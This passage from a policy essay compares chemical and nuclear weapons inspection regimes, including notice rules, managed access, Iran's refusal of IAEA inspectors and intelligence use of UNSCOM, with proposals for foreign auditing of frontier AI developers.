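The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state demand a "challenge inspection" of another that it suspects of cheating, and no citizen of either state may serve on the team. The accusing state may ask to send an observer, but the inspected state may refuse. A similar nationality rule for AI would prevent the accuser and the developer's home government from placing their own citizens on the team. It would also exclude every American specialist from an inspection of a Californian developer, and few people elsewhere have the same experience.

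### Immunity and notice

A host government can't prosecute IAEA inspectors for what they say, write or do as part of their work. The IAEA's agreement on immunities also protects them from arrest during an inspection and their papers from seizure. OPCW inspectors have much the same protection as diplomats, and governments must give them visas valid for at least two years. The head of either organisation can waive an inspector's immunity so that a crime can be prosecuted. A London firm auditing a Californian developer would have no such protection against visa refusals, subpoenas or sanctions.

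The treaties also set how much warning a government gets.

| Type of inspection | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| IAEA, routine | One week at most sites; 24 hours for the most sensitive material; none for a random share of visits |
| IAEA, under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours; two hours for another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| OPCW, routine, at industrial chemical plants | 48 or 120 hours, depending on the chemicals |
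| OPCW, challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team reaches the country |

In a challenge inspection, the host can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the site, or five days including the 12 hours' notice. The team can spend part of the wait watching what leaves by road. This helps when the evidence is bulky, such as a tank of nerve agent, but would be of little use against a developer that could delete a file or send it abroad in minutes.

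### Protecting secrets during a visit

Managed access means letting inspectors in while hiding what they don't need to see. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. The Additional Protocol also protects commercial secrets, as long as the IAEA can still do its job.

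Inspections can work even where the secret and the evidence are in the same room, as they are at uranium enrichment plants. The design of the centrifuges is commercially valuable and could help another country build a bomb. In the early 1980s, the IAEA and several governments agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year at very short notice. Inspectors look for changes to the pipework and for traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level, which doesn't require learning how to build a centrifuge.

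An AI developer could let auditors select projects at random, as weapons inspectors select buildings. Suppose the developer has 20 internal projects, two of which break its safety rules. An auditor who examines five projects chosen at random has a 45 per cent chance of picking at least one of the two. With ten projects, the chance rises to 76 per cent, and the developer still keeps half its projects private.

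The other methods are harder to copy, because they rely on a measurement that gives a clear answer and reveals little else. A chemist can report that a sample contains no nerve agent without disclosing what the plant makes. No comparable test can show how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, which is partly why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence on that question.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

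No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. An accused state would find it hard to block one, because the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 countries) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

Governments have probably avoided requesting challenge inspections for political reasons, though they rarely explain such decisions. A request could reveal what the accuser's intelligence services know. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim innocence, and it might demand an inspection of the accuser in return. Governments have also had less confrontational options. In 2014, when reports of chemical attacks in Syria continued after the country joined the convention, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission with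 Syria's agreement.

The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, though nobody can tell how much. An AI treaty that relied on governments accusing each other would probably face the same reluctance, whereas routine or random inspections don't require an accusation.

### Iran's refusals

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors, reportedly including French and German citizens, after Western governments criticised Iran at the agency's board. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. Other inspectors could still enter the plants, so the IAEA mainly lost expertise in interpreting what inspectors saw there.

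Since June 2025 Iran has also denied access. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Tabnak's Persian version of a November 2026 IAEA report, describes how this happened. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although Grossi insisted that a country could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on Iran.

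Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in Iran in 2025, but a second war in February 2026 interrupted their work again. After that they visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, once in June (Dünya, *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*, 2026) and once in September. They have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025.

The IAEA therefore can't say where Iran's most dangerous uranium is. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that the IAEA should normally check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 had gone 17 months without checking it. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to see on the day the strikes began.

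The November report states that the IAEA can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, which is not the same as finding that it has. The IAEA can still tell other governments exactly what it has been unable to check, because Iran had to declare its material and sites beforehand. An AI auditor can give such a warning only if it has a similar list of the developer's models and training runs.

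Iran gives several reasons for its refusal. In a note to the IAEA's board, it argued that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, according to Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA couldn't demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes.

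At the IAEA's board meeting ten days earlier, the United States, Britain, France and Germany had pointed out that, according to Grossi, nothing technical prevents access. They accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, since one of the four governments demanding inspections had bombed the sites. But danger can't fully explain the refusal, because Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr during the same conflict.

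In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi told the council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that Iran still considers itself bound by the treaty, on which its safeguards agreement is based. The obligation has given other governments grounds to complain, but it hasn't got inspectors back into the sites.

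### How spies used the inspectors in Iraq

Iran also worries about what happens to the information inspectors collect. In a letter to the IAEA in autumn 2026, it stressed the need for confidentiality and objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. No public evidence shows that the IAEA gave its inspectors' findings to the countries that bombed Iran, but intelligence services have used a UN inspection body before.

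In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying many of them. They also gave it intelligence, which it needed because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. From the mid-1990s, UNSCOM itself intercepted Iraqi communications, with equipment and help from several governments, to learn how Iraq was deceiving the inspectors.

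In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and listening equipment in UNSCOM's operations without its leaders' knowledge. UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi sites that sent pictures to Baghdad by radio relay. American technicians who worked on the system hid antennas in it that picked up Iraqi military communications. Information gathered to verify disarmament could therefore help the United States choose military targets.

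Iraq, which had been hiding weapons programmes, had long accused the inspectors of spying. In late 1997 it expelled the Americans among them, and UNSCOM withdrew most of the others rather than let Iraq select its staff by nationality. Inspectors returned within weeks but left again in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A few months later, revelations that Iraq had been right about some of the spying made it almost impossible for UNSCOM to go back.

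In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, which worked under stricter rules:

- Its inspectors were UN employees instead of experts on loan, and they could not take instructions from their own governments.
- It recruited from a wider range of countries.
- A share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for it, through a UN account, so Iraq funded its inspectors without choosing them.
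- Governments could give it intelligence but could expect none in return. Its head, Hans Blix, limited the number of people who handled such information.

UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months, before the American-led invasion. Its rules removed the most obvious conflicts of loyalty, but they couldn't rule out that an inspector secretly worked for a government.

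A developer that admits a foreign auditor has the same worry about spying, and so does its government. The UNSCOM case suggests that background checks on the auditor's staff are not enough, because much of the spying was done with equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host examine inspectors' equipment on arrival. OpenAI avoids the problem by having Apollo's team work on OpenAI's machines, but this could also let OpenAI see what the evaluators are looking at.

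Auditors can also lose secrets without being disloyal. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters. A small evaluator holding transcripts from unreleased models would also be a tempting target, and probably an easier one, wherever it is based.

### What governments have proposed for AI

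In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland led a call for tighter control of frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as signatories. It calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, "with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks", and for UN member states to explore creating an institution able to "enable verification".

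The call has no rule on evaluators' nationality, and it doesn't specify who would appoint them, who would decide what access is sufficient, or what would happen to a company that refused. An institution that enables verification might send its own inspectors into companies, or it might only compare reports from national testing bodies, which would leave each home government in control of access.

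The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because foreign inspectors would most want to visit their developers. According to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He didn't rule out foreign evaluators whom an American company invites, but an international body with a right of entry would need the sort of agreement he rejected.

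In November President Macron brought governments and companies together in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The US Treasury Secretary attended, but the list doesn't include the United States.

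The declaration commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings. It calls for third-party evaluation that is "credible, competent and independent", criteria that foreign and domestic evaluators can both meet. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers also promise to make evaluation by qualified independent experts easier. This promise to cooperate is much weaker than a right of entry.

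Under the declaration, "competent national authorities" oversee developers' compliance with safety standards. A home government could therefore still decide which evaluators' work counts. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's statement on the declaration also gives no timetable or penalties.

ABC Color also says that governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report serious risks. These could especially help foreign auditors. UNSCOM relied on intelligence services partly because it needed to know where to look, and an auditor could learn this from an employee's tip instead of depending on a spy agency. But the tip would help the auditor only if the government that received it passed it on.

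### What a company can copy without a treaty

A developer could adopt many of the inspectorates' rules by contract. It could agree to object to anyone in a proposed pool of auditors within 30 days, before any audit, and give up the right to remove a person once an audit had begun. It could exclude citizens of a country whose government had accused it of wrongdoing. It could examine the auditors' equipment and require them to keep its secrets for years afterwards, as the OPCW does with its staff. It could also promise that if it withheld a document, it would answer the auditor's question another way. A London firm with such a contract would be in a stronger position than Apollo is at OpenAI.

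The contract could not bind governments. A developer can promise not to sue its auditor, but it can't grant immunity from arrest, guarantee a visa or override an export control. American law allows the president to extend diplomatic-style immunities to international organisations in which the United States takes part, but a private London firm would not qualify. If the developer refused access it had promised, the auditor could publish the refusal or go to court, but it would have no equivalent of the IAEA's board to complain to.

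With a treaty, a government can require its own companies to admit foreign inspectors, as the United States has done for its chemical industry. Under a 1998 law, officials can seek a warrant if a company refuses to admit OPCW inspectors, and a company can sue the US government for damages if an inspector harms its business, for example by revealing a trade secret. An AI developer worried about leaks might find this right to sue more reassuring than a confidentiality agreement with a small foreign nonprofit that couldn't afford to pay for the loss of a valuable secret.

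The same law also limits what foreign inspectors can do. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples to laboratories outside the country. The United States lets the IAEA inspect its civilian nuclear sites, except those with direct national security significance. If it ever accepted foreign inspection of AI developers, it would probably want similar exceptions. The government already treated Mythos 5 as a security matter when it barred foreigners from using the model, so the exceptions might cover the models that foreign auditors most need to examine.
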